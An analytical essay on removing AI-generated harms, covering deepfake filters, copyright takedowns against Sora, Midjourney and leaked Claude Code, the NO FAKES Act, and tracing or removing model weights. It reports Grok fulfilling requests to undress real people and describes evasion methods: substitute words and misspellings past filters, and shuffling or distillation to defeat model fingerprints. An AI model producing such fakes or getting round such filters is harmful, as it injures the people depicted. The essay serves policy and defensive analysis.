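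For intimate fakes, a company can avoid reference pictures by refusing all requests to undress a real person in an uploaded photograph. It can do this without knowing who the person is, and even if the person never learns of the request. But to block a cartoon character, the company needs to know what the character looks like and whether its owner objects.

Requests for intimate fakes are difficult to recognise. Fontana and colleagues sorted the abusive requests that Grok had fulfilled on X, and many fitted several categories. About 60 per cent asked for more revealing clothing, 54 per cent for a sexualised outfit, and 42 per cent for clothes to be removed or nudity increased. A filter that blocked only requests for nudity would miss much of this. Users can also produce the same picture through a series of small edits, so the researchers recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation.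 They cite an audit of 43 Grok incidents in which users had used substitute words to get past the safeguards.

Government purchasing could also push developers to build such filters. The Berkman Klein Center describes a bill, approved by the Senate Intelligence Committee in May 2026, that would require US intelligence agencies to vet AI models for safeguards against CSAM and NCII. The agencies would have to remove applications without these safeguards from national security systems.

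### What copyright owners have obtained

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with an app for sharing the results, on 30 September 2025. A living person was supposed to appear only after recording herself and giving permission, but a fictional character could appear unless its owner had objected. Users immediately filled the app with famous cartoon characters. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that copyright owners would get more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for people.

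OpenAI changed its policy in three days, before any studio had sued it over Sora 2. That fits both the liability view and Moore and Clayton's finding that determined complainants get results. Performers also obtained changes. After the actor Bryan Cranston complained that Sora had reproduced his voice and likeness without permission, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on 20 October, jointly with him and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

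Users found the new filters easy to evade, since a misspelt title or a description of a character could get through when the name was blocked. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, but in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service, so the licensed version never had a proper trial.

Actors still object to any rule that requires them to opt out. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that "opt-out isn't consent—let alone informed consent" (Legis1, *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms*, 2026).

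Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The three companies then sued the Chinese firm MiniMax over its video generator. Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity, so it could block their characters too. That is a good argument that blocking is technically possible, but cartoon characters raise a legal question that gore doesn't, because some uses of them are fair. *Cox* helps a generator less than it helps an internet provider, since the studios accuse Midjourney of making the copies itself.

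Music suits matching better than pictures do. When Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025, the companies announced a licensed service with fingerprinting and filters. An audio fingerprint identifies a recording from features of its sound, as Content ID does, so it can catch an output that reproduces an existing track but not a new song in a famous singer's style. The companies also planned a "walled garden" that would keep songs inside the service, so users couldn't post either kind elsewhere.

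### Complaints about an output that may return

When a host deletes a file, anyone can check that it is gone. A model has no such file to delete, and the next user may get nearly the same result from a slightly different request.

Anthropic and a group of music publishers agreed on a way to apply notices to this problem. The publishers had sued because Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. Under the agreement, which a federal judge approved in January 2025, Anthropic must keep its filters against reproducing lyrics. If the publishers find a failure, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate promptly and tell them what it will do. Because the notice is about a weakness in the filters, a repair protects against more than the one output in the complaint.

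It is hard to know whether the repair worked because a model's outputs vary by chance. Suppose a model reproduces the lyrics once in every 200 attempts on average. If the company tests it 100 times, it has a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never seeing them. It would need about 600 tests in a row without the lyrics to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below one in 200, and those tests would cover only one way of asking.

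Blocking a name is a cruder filter that avoids the uncertainty. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block reliably stops the false claim, but it also stops every true sentence that names him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

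### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube has tried to extend the idea behind Content ID from recordings to faces. A creator enrols by submitting an identity document and a short video of her face. Software looks for that face in other people's uploads and shows her the matches. She can ask YouTube to remove any that are AI fakes. In October 2025 YouTube began offering this to members of its partner programme, which shares advertising income with creators. By March 2026 about 4 million creators were eligible, and YouTube was extending the tool to some politicians, officials and journalists.

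A copyright owner can have Content ID block every match automatically, but likeness detection can't sensibly work that way because most videos showing a person's face are genuine. If a newsreader appears in 500 real clips and two fakes, the software may find all 502, and somebody has to pick out the fakes. YouTube lets the newsreader make the first selection and then applies its privacy rules, which take parody into account.

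In March 2026 Amjad Hanif, a YouTube executive, said that there were very few removal requests and that most matches were harmless or even good for the creator's business. That is reassuring about the creators who enrolled, but they publish their faces for a living, and a private woman with a vengeful former partner may see quite different matches.

Face matching at this scale also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a site receives 20 million videos a day and its software wrongly matches a given face to one video in a million. Each enrolled person would then get 20 false matches a day. Reducing that to one every 50 days would require an error rate of one in a billion. Another drawback of enrolment is that a person must give the company a scan of her face, whereas StopNCII never receives the picture she wants to protect.

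### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give people a right against such fakes that resembles copyright. Senator Chris Coons introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, with 15 co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Law360 also reported the approval in *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

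The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness. It covers "digital replicas", highly realistic computer-generated representations of an identifiable person. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so a victim could sue a network that ignored her notice. Currently, only the photographer of a picture has that kind of claim.

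A platform that had tried in good faith to meet its duties would owe at least $25,000 per work, and one that hadn't could owe up to $750,000. In the earlier calculation, an intimate picture earned its host $1, and the host's chance of having to pay was one in a million. If it owed $25,000, the host would do better to remove the picture once that chance exceeded one in 25,000. The bill also raises that chance, because a successful plaintiff recovers her legal fees and doesn't have to register anything first.

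Her notice would look much like a copyright notice. The platform would have to act "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". Like "expeditiously" in Section 512, that phrase sets no fixed deadline, so the Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit would probably still be more useful for intimate fakes.

The bill goes further than the Take It Down Act on repeat uploads. A platform that mainly carries users' uploads would have to remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of a reported fake. The platform chooses the matching tool, but under the bill's definition a fingerprint must make it "effectively certain" that the tool won't confuse two different items. An exact hash meets that standard, so a platform could comply with software that misses a recompressed copy. A perceptual hash with a loose matching threshold might not qualify.

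Few makers of AI tools would be liable under the bill. It covers a tool only if its maker designed or marketed it mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", or if it has little other commercial use. It would cover a program built to imitate one named singer, but not a general image generator, even if some customers misused it. A nudification app might also fall outside the bill, because the customer, not the maker, chooses whom it undresses.

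Free speech groups dislike the notice system. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), published by EFF, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the damages would push platforms to over-remove, although TikTok and YouTube support the bill. The bill's exceptions for news, satire and documentaries address part of the objection, but they don't apply to sexually explicit replicas.

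Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The new counter-notice requires a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically. But a person who sends a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith would owe at least $25,000. That penalty is much stronger than Section 512(f), under which careless senders usually avoid liability.

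Senator Ted Cruz, who had raised concerns about the bill in committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A second fake of the same woman

Suppose the former boyfriend posts a fake nude on Monday. The woman reports it, and the network removes it by Wednesday and shares its hash with StopNCII, as the FTC recommends. On Thursday he posts a recompressed copy. On Friday he posts a new fake made from a different snapshot.

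The Thursday copy's hash might differ from the original's in 8 of 256 bits, well within the usual threshold of 31. The Friday picture's hash would probably differ in about 120 bits, as an unrelated photograph's would.

| System | Recompressed copy on Thursday | New fake on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act request | Probably a new request, unless the network chooses to block near matches | New request and another 48 hours |
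| StopNCII hash | Match on participating sites | No match |
| NO FAKES Act fingerprint, if the bill passes | Match only if the network's tool tolerates recompression | No match, so she needs a new notice |
| Face matching, if she has enrolled | Flagged | Flagged, along with genuine pictures of her |
| Filter in the generator | No effect, because he generates nothing new | Refusal, unless he evades the filter or runs his own model |

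If he had made the second fake from the same snapshot and kept the pose and background, the two hashes might be close enough to match. But her original holiday picture could then match too, and the network might block it when she posted it herself.

Of the systems that act after a picture is posted, only face matching finds the new fake without another complaint. The network could also close the man's account after the first complaint. That rule, borrowed from Section 512, works even if the second picture is very different, at least until he opens a new account. Oddly, the NO FAKES Act requires a policy on repeat violators from services such as web hosts and app stores that join its system, but not from social networks, which have the fingerprint duty instead.

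### Harms that leave nothing to match

A fake nude depicts a real woman and a pirated character copies an original, but instructions for making a nerve agent do neither. A model can also word the same instructions in many ways, so a hash of one answer won't match the next. Comparing answers by meaning helps a little, but instructions for making a chemical may be very close in meaning to a lawful article on how inspectors detect it. AI companies therefore use classifiers, which are models trained on many examples to recognise a dangerous subject. A complaint can add an example to the training set, but each new answer still has to be classified separately.

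False medical advice is harder still, because the same sentence can be right for one person and dangerous for another. A chatbot that recommends ibuprofen for a sore back gives most adults reasonable advice, but could seriously harm someone with advanced kidney disease. Neither a list of forbidden answers nor a classifier that reads only the answer can distinguish these cases, so the chatbot has to ask about kidney disease before it replies.

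## Whether model weights can be taken down

A company's filter won't stop the woman's former boyfriend if he runs his own copy of an image generator, so she may want the site that offers the weights to remove them. Developers have asked for the same thing after their own models leaked.

Each download of a model's weights is a complete working copy, so removing the file affects only people who haven't downloaded it yet. Even the largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, fits on a home computer's disk. Its 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

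The files people make for sexual fakes are usually much smaller. Most are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which store a small set of changes to a public model and can teach it one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, 96 per cent of whom were women. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each. A takedown notice sent today wouldn't remove any of those copies.

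### Tracing a model to its parent

To stop re-uploads, a site would have to recognise altered versions of a model. An exact hash stops matching as soon as someone trains the model a little further, and uploaders often don't say which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, list no parent.

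Their tool reads samples of the numbers in two models, taken from the same positions in each, and treats them as two long lists, a and b. One of its main measures is:

**similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)**

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. If further training changes a tiny model's only two numbers from 3 and −4 to 3.1 and −3.9, the similarity between the two versions is 0.9996. The method works because further training of real models also changes most numbers only slightly. A compressed copy of one well-known model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

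In the main test the tool found the right parent for all 13 derived models and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. Both samples are small. A tool that wrongly linked 2.8 per cent of unrelated pairs would still make no mistakes on 107 of them about one time in 20 (0.972¹⁰⁷). Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models in July 2026, so checking them all for descendants of one banned model at that error rate would wrongly flag about 80,000.

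Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for detecting copied models can make, so theirs gives no verdict when the evidence is only moderate. They mention a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

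*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes how an investigator who can only query a model over the internet, and can't read its weights, can test whether it descends from another model. The investigator sends random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first word or word fragment that each produces. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

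For example, suppose that the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. The standard error of the difference between those shares is about 0.022, so the gap of 0.17 is more than seven standard errors, and chance would almost never produce it. The researchers also tighten the threshold as they add controls, because each extra comparison raises the odds of a fluke.

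On two sets of models, more than 600 in all, this test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were correct. A model-sharing site should expect a larger share of the reported links to be false, because most of the models in the tests were derived from one of the candidates, whereas very few models on a large site descend from any particular banned one.

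Ordinary alterations don't hide a model's origin very well. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a score calculated from model weights stayed close to 1, the value for a model that is certainly a descendant, after several common changes to GPT-2, an early language model.

| Change to the model | Versions tested | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the numbers to shrink the file | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
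| Merging in a LoRA | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Further training, one pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30 to 70 per cent of the weights | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |

Heavier training lowers some weight-based scores further. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two older weight-based scores dropped clearly for some extensively retrained models, while a newer method's scores stayed near 1 for all the extensively retrained models.

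Copied models are harder to identify when someone has deliberately disguised them. The units in a layer of a neural network work side by side, so a programmer can shuffle their order, rearrange the connecting weights to match, and get a model that gives identical answers. In the tiny example, swapping 3 and −4 changes the similarity from 1 to −0.96. Bin Adil and Aamir include a measure that shuffling doesn't affect, but they concede that published attacks have beaten fingerprints previously thought robust. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade their test. Someone can also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, which is called distillation. The two models then have no weights in common, so comparing weights can't connect them.

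A site would also have to decide how much a model can derive from a removed one before it must be removed too. People often blend several models into one by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a blend whose maker had published its proportions as 36, 34 and 30 per cent of three parents, and their tool recovered each share to within about one percentage point. Nobody knows whether a court order to remove one parent would also cover the blend. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method, tested on 455 models, for finding all of a model's likely ancestors at a chosen level of confidence, which suits blends because they have several parents.

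None of this helps much with a LoRA trained to generate images of a private woman. Its parent is a public image generator with thousands of lawful derivatives, so tracing the parent doesn't distinguish her former boyfriend's LoRA from one that generates watercolours.

### Copyright notices about LLaMA and Claude Code

Developers have mostly tried to recover leaked material through copyright. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, says it posts the takedown notices it accepts in a public archive after removing personal details.

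Meta at first gave the LLaMA weights only to approved researchers. In early March 2023 somebody released them as a torrent, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to one another, so no single host can delete it. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about a GitHub repository that held a program for downloading the weights. GitHub disabled that repository and all its forks (copies made by other users), 403 repositories in total, but the torrent kept working.

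Meta hadn't listed the forks. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) requires a complainant to investigate and name each one, because forks can differ greatly from the original. But GitHub now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent. Meta's agent alleged this after looking at what they called a representative number of forks.

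The same exception caused a much larger removal in 2026. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in an update. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), but no model weights. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent a notice the same day.

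Ars Technica reported that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, but Anthropic had also alleged that most forks in the network infringed, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100. That network included forks of Anthropic's own public repository, which the company had invited people to copy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a set of instructions.

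Anthropic told reporters that the notice had reached more repositories than intended, according to Analytics Insight, and withdrew it for all but one repository and 96 forks. GitHub restored the rest, about 99 per cent of the repositories it had disabled. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) refers to thousands of notices, but GitHub had applied a single notice to thousands of repositories.

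Anthropic corrected its own mistake within hours, so the developers affected by the over-removal didn't have to send counter-notices and wait 10 business days. A complainant with a smaller reputation to protect might not have corrected it, and Section 512(f) wouldn't have penalized an honest mistake.

GitHub has kept the practice. In November 2026 it applied a notice from the games company Take-Two to a network of 3,007 repositories, according to The Raytrace's *Take-Two asks GitHub to remove Grand Theft Auto VI PC project* (2026). Jenkins reports 2,661 notices and 47,288 affected repositories for 2025, about 18 repositories per notice.

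Removal worked less well against people who changed the code. A Korean developer used OpenAI's programming assistant to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. The rewrite received about 100,000 bookmarks and was still on GitHub a month later. Whether it infringes copyright is untested. It resembles distillation, since both use an AI system to reproduce what the original does without copying the file.

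### Whether developers own their weights

A copyright notice about weights depends on somebody owning a copyright in them, which is doubtful. US copyright requires a human author. Meta's engineers chose the training text and designed the network, but a computer calculated each of the 65 billion weights. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court decided that a work needs some creativity to be copyrighted, however much effort and money went into it.

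Developers can argue that choosing the data and the training method involves plenty of creative judgement. But copyright protects the expression an author produces, and nobody chose the individual weights for their expressive effect. Copyright has become harder to claim even in ordinary software. Jenkins repeats a report that Claude wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code, and she questions how much copyright protection the code has.

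The doubt made no visible difference in 2023, because hosts mainly check the form of a notice. At the time, Meta was defending itself against authors who accused it of training on their books, and Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* pointed to a report on the contrast.

Licence terms offer another route to removal. Techyon, summarising a forum post, reported that in May 2026 a project that publishes altered versions of open models deleted its versions of Llama after receiving a legal notice from a representative of Meta. It is unclear whether Meta relied on copyright or on the licence. The project then announced mirrors and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

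### Whether weights contain copies of the training works

The people whose work a developer trained on can make a different argument, that if the weights contain copies of their songs or photographs, distributing the weights distributes the copies, and a Section 512 notice would be a natural remedy. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether a model's weights contain copies.

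On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect patterns learned from all the training data. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though they were spread over many numbers as probabilities, because a user could get them back out. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining allows a developer to copy works for analysis but not to keep them in the finished model.

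A week earlier the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain. It argued instead that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but ruled that the weights weren't one because they had never stored Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks that appeared in some outputs.

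The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy question.

The results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the evidence differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. Getty didn't claim that the weights contained its pictures, and argued that it was enough that the training would have been unlawful if done in Britain. A version of Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and was trained on more than 2 billion pictures, which leaves about two bytes for each, so the weights can hold only a few of them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered only about 100 near-copies from 175 million pictures generated with the captions of the most frequently repeated training images.

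American law is unsettled too. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the theory that the LLaMA models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books, calling it "nonsensical" (quoted in Willison 2023). In a 2025 draft report, the U.S. Copyright Office took a position closer to Munich's, saying the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression.

If other courts adopted Munich's approach, one lyricist could in principle ask a site to delete an entire open-weight model because it reproduces her lyrics. Thousands of people who use the model for other things would then lose access. A company that keeps its weights private can give the lyricist most of what she wants by filtering the model's output, with much less disruption. A site that distributes the weights can't install that filter on other people's computers, so it must either keep hosting the whole model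 or delete it.

The Munich approach might suit the woman whose face is in a LoRA better than it suits a songwriter. Suppose her former boyfriend trained a 100-megabyte LoRA on 20 selfies she took. That is 5 megabytes per picture, probably more than the pictures themselves took up. Memorisation is far more likely at that size than at two bytes a picture, though the size doesn't prove that the file holds copies. If the LoRA reproduces one of her selfies almost exactly, she could argue that it contains her work and send a takedown notice as the photographer. She would have to run the model to check whether it does, and she would have no copyright claim if he had taken the photographs himself.

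### How model-sharing sites decide

Sites can also remove models under their own rules, without a legal claim. Gorwa and Veale (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2024) studied incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They regard models as one of the hardest things a platform has had to moderate, because a model can contain unlawful material and is also a tool with many uses. A moderator can see what a photograph shows, but unless she runs a model, she has only the name, description and sample pictures that the uploader chose.

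The sites have responded with licences that prohibit certain uses, restrictions on who may download a model, automated scanning and public discussion of their rules. Gorwa and Veale consider all of these measures limited. A licence restrains only people who care about it. Restricting access works better because a site can make people identify themselves before downloading, but it doesn't affect copies already in circulation, as the LLaMA leak showed.

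Civitai used to allow models of real people while banning sexual pictures of them on the site. The ban covered only what people posted, so users could still make the pictures at home. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. The new rule was much easier to apply, because a moderator only has to recognise that a model imitates someone, not find out whether that person agreed. But it also excludes people with a lawful purpose, such as a performer who shares a model of herself.

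Users started re-hosting the models almost at once. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that they had put more than 5,000 of them on another large model-sharing site, equal to about one-seventh of the nearly 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The two counts don't cover exactly the same files, and other copies went to less visible places, but the comparison suggests that many of the models didn't reappear on a major site straight away.

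### The forums after Civitai's ban

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of the ban in 282,154 comments from a large anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit groups about sexual AI images. They read samples themselves and used software to label the rest by what each person was doing, such as requesting a fake, posting one or teaching others.

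Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources on the message board rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers describe as possible displacement from Civitai. This evidence is thin because their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, with no earlier period for comparison. Conversations on the board are more persuasive. One user complained that people had had to make private LoRAs since Civitai's ban and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted. Members also traded files through torrents, file-sharing services and encrypted messaging groups, and kept guides that linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women.

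A few skilled members could make fake pictures for everyone who can't, but on this board they mostly didn't. Software counted 17,702 requests for a fake, and only 62 of them, or 0.4 per cent, got a reply with a picture. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the software missed some replies and others may have gone through private channels. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that most opening posts in a similar section were requests, but a large number of requests doesn't mean that many were met.

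Some users learned to make fakes themselves. Of 172 named members who posted fakes, 71 had started out in another role, and 40 of those had earlier exchanged messages with someone who taught others how to make them. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that disrupting the teachers could matter more than deleting pictures. They may be right, but they don't report how many members talked to a teacher and never made anything, so we can't tell from the figures whether the teaching led members to start making fakes. The named members are also a tiny minority on a board where more than 95 per cent of posts are anonymous.

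They identify payment companies, model-sharing sites and file-sharing services as chokepoints, meaning businesses that many abusers depend on and that regulators can find. In a small example from Reddit, one undressing app dominated the promotional posts until October 2025, when its operator changed its terms to let it cancel the credits users earned by recruiting others. Promotion of that app then collapsed, though some users moved to rivals.

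### Whether incomplete removal is worth having

People who defend removing weights argue that, even if some copies survive, removal makes the files harder to find and keeps casual users out, much as most people stopped pirating music once paying became easier than searching. The 0.4 per cent figure supports this argument, because it suggests that people without the skill or the files often go without.

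Removing model weights does less good when people can easily switch to another tool. Suppose 1,000 people want a sexual fake of someone, 100 of them could set up a model unaided, and another 400 could do so only with ready-made LoRAs. If sites remove the LoRAs, the 100 still make their fakes. If the other 900 all ask for help and about four of them get a picture, the total falls from 500 to 104. But if 300 of the 900 use an undressing app instead, it falls only to about 400. These numbers are invented, but casual users do have that option. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 such apps advertised or discussed on Reddit. Removing weights therefore does much more good alongside bans on the apps.

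Removal probably also works better on obscure files than on famous ones. A torrent survives only while somebody keeps sharing it. Thousands of people may keep a leaked Meta model or a LoRA of a film star. Few people would keep a LoRA of a woman with a small Instagram following unless they knew her, so deleting the public copy could come close to eliminating it. Hawkins and colleagues found models of such women among the variants. Removal cannot help a woman whose former boyfriend made his own LoRA of her and never uploaded it.

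The case for partial removal also depends on harm growing with the number of users. That is roughly true of sexual fakes, where there are fewer victims when fewer people make them. It is much less true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Removal would mostly discourage people who would never have succeeded, while a single capable person with a saved copy could still do enormous damage. The useful time to make a decision about such a model is therefore before anyone publishes its weights.

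## Who would send the notices when the harm has no single owner

Suppose a site hosts a model that helps people break into hospital computers, and would delete it if shown that it was dangerous. Somebody still has to find the model, test it and write to the site. Film studios do similar work because piracy costs them sales, and they can pay specialist firms to send millions of notices. Governments, companies and donors fund the hotlines that report CSAM. Victims of NCII do the work themselves, at their own expense, because the pictures are of them.

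No one has the kind of stake in a possible hospital break-in that a copyright owner has in their own work. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but if it falls on 10 million people, each person's expected loss is a tenth of a cent. Testing the model and writing a convincing notice might take $2,000 worth of an expert's time. The notice is worth sending for the 10 million people together, but none of them gains enough to send it alone.

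The main obstacle to borrowing copyright's methods is that a harm with no single owner may have no complainant. Moore and Clayton found that removal depends heavily on how hard the complainant presses. A government could pay someone to send the notices, though deciding whom to pay is harder than estimating the work. Suppose one in 10,000 of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models deserved a notice and each notice took an expert a week. On these figures, which I invented for illustration, the work would occupy six people for about a year, plus the time needed to find the models.

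### Trusted flaggers

In the EU, national regulators can already appoint organisations as trusted flaggers under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act if they are expert in finding illegal content, accurate, and independent of the platforms. Platforms must deal with their notices before those of ordinary users, but still decide whether to remove anything, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Act also sets no deadline in hours. Truong and colleagues point out that it replaced the fixed limits in German and Austrian law with a duty to act "in a timely manner".

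Of the 71 organisations on the Commission's list, 23 cover intellectual property, where owners already had the best reasons to complain, and none covers AI models. The list includes public bodies, such as Ireland's central bank for fraud and Latvia's cyber incident team for cyber violence, so a national cyber agency could presumably apply too.

The French child protection charity e-Enfance runs a helpline and says it sends social networks more notices than any other trusted flagger in Europe. Its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) shows how differently platforms treated those notices.

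| Platform | Notices in 2025 | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |

Much of the gap in removal rates probably comes from the platforms, since the same staff prepared all the notices. Some notices may have been wrong, though, and the material surely varied from site to site. X answered every notice but removed fewer than a quarter of the items. A good reporting system doesn't guarantee removal. Discord has a dedicated portal for trusted flaggers but still left most of the items up.

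Each report took e-Enfance 60 to 75 minutes. Its 4,150 removal requests in 2025, including those about private messaging services, would have kept about three people busy full-time. Trusted flagger status brings no money to pay them. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed staff at seven trusted flaggers, one of which had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Meta accepts 20 web addresses per report, and another platform accepts ten, through a link that expires after an hour. Flaggers can accept only negligible sums from platforms, so the companies that create the work don't pay for it.

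The interviewees who reported intellectual property infringements had a very high success rate, and one called such cases "a little more black and white". Consumer protection reports went less smoothly. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, Facebook took seven days to act on a German consumer federation's report of a fraudulent shop, and AliExpress removed none of the three items the federation reported in 2025.

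The larger difficulty with dangerous models is that trusted flaggers may report only illegal content. Publishing a general model that could also help an attacker is usually legal, so a flagger would have nothing to report until legislators decided which models a site may not host. A site could act sooner by choosing its own flaggers. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms.

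### Orders with a one-hour limit

The EU's terrorist content regulation requires no private complainant. Since 2022, national authorities have been able to order a host to remove terrorist material, or block access to it, within one hour. The host must comply even if it plans to challenge the order.

Hosts do obey orders to remove terrorist content. Dutch authorities issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total, and hosts carried out almost all of them on time, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). In Germany the federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, and hosts failed to carry out about two of them (0.8 per cent), according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). X, which removed so little for e-Enfance, promises in its *TERREG Report 2025* to withhold content in the EU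 within an hour of a valid order. Terrorist propaganda is easier to judge than bullying, but the penalty for ignoring an order must explain some of the difference in how hosts respond.

Much of the delay comes before the removal order. Dutch staff search by hand, assess whether each item is illegal and check with the police that removing it won't spoil an investigation. They drop about three-quarters of what they flag, because it doesn't meet the legal definition or is already gone. Testing a model would take longer. If the tests took five days, cutting the host's deadline from 24 hours to one hour would shorten the whole process by only about 16 per cent.

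The orders also make the state both complainant and judge. Uploaders or hosts objected to six of the German orders, and all six objections succeeded. Nobody has objected to a Dutch order, so no court has checked the Dutch authority's reading of the law. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 62 experts and found that smaller hosts in particular are likely to defer to the authorities.

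Most German removal requests now bypass the formal order procedure. The police sent hosts 29,792 non-binding requests in 2025, up from 7,240 in 2023, and hosts complied with more than nine in ten. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in formal orders, from 482 to 245, to the increased use of these requests. Hosts know that an order may follow, so a request works nearly as well as an order but lacks its safeguards.

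### Regulators, AI institutes and developers with stolen weights

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned the model-sharing site Hugging Face that Australians were using its models to make child abuse material. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to prevent such misuse. Hugging Face must enforce those terms once it learns of a breach, even if the report comes from an ordinary user, or the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This arrangement doesn't depend on an owner or a listed complainant, but it covers only child abuse and pro-terror material. The European Commission is also examining a report about abusive image tools on Hugging Face, according to MLex.

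AI security institutes have more of the right expertise. The UK's institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. But the government set it up to do research, not to regulate, so a site could ignore a letter from it.

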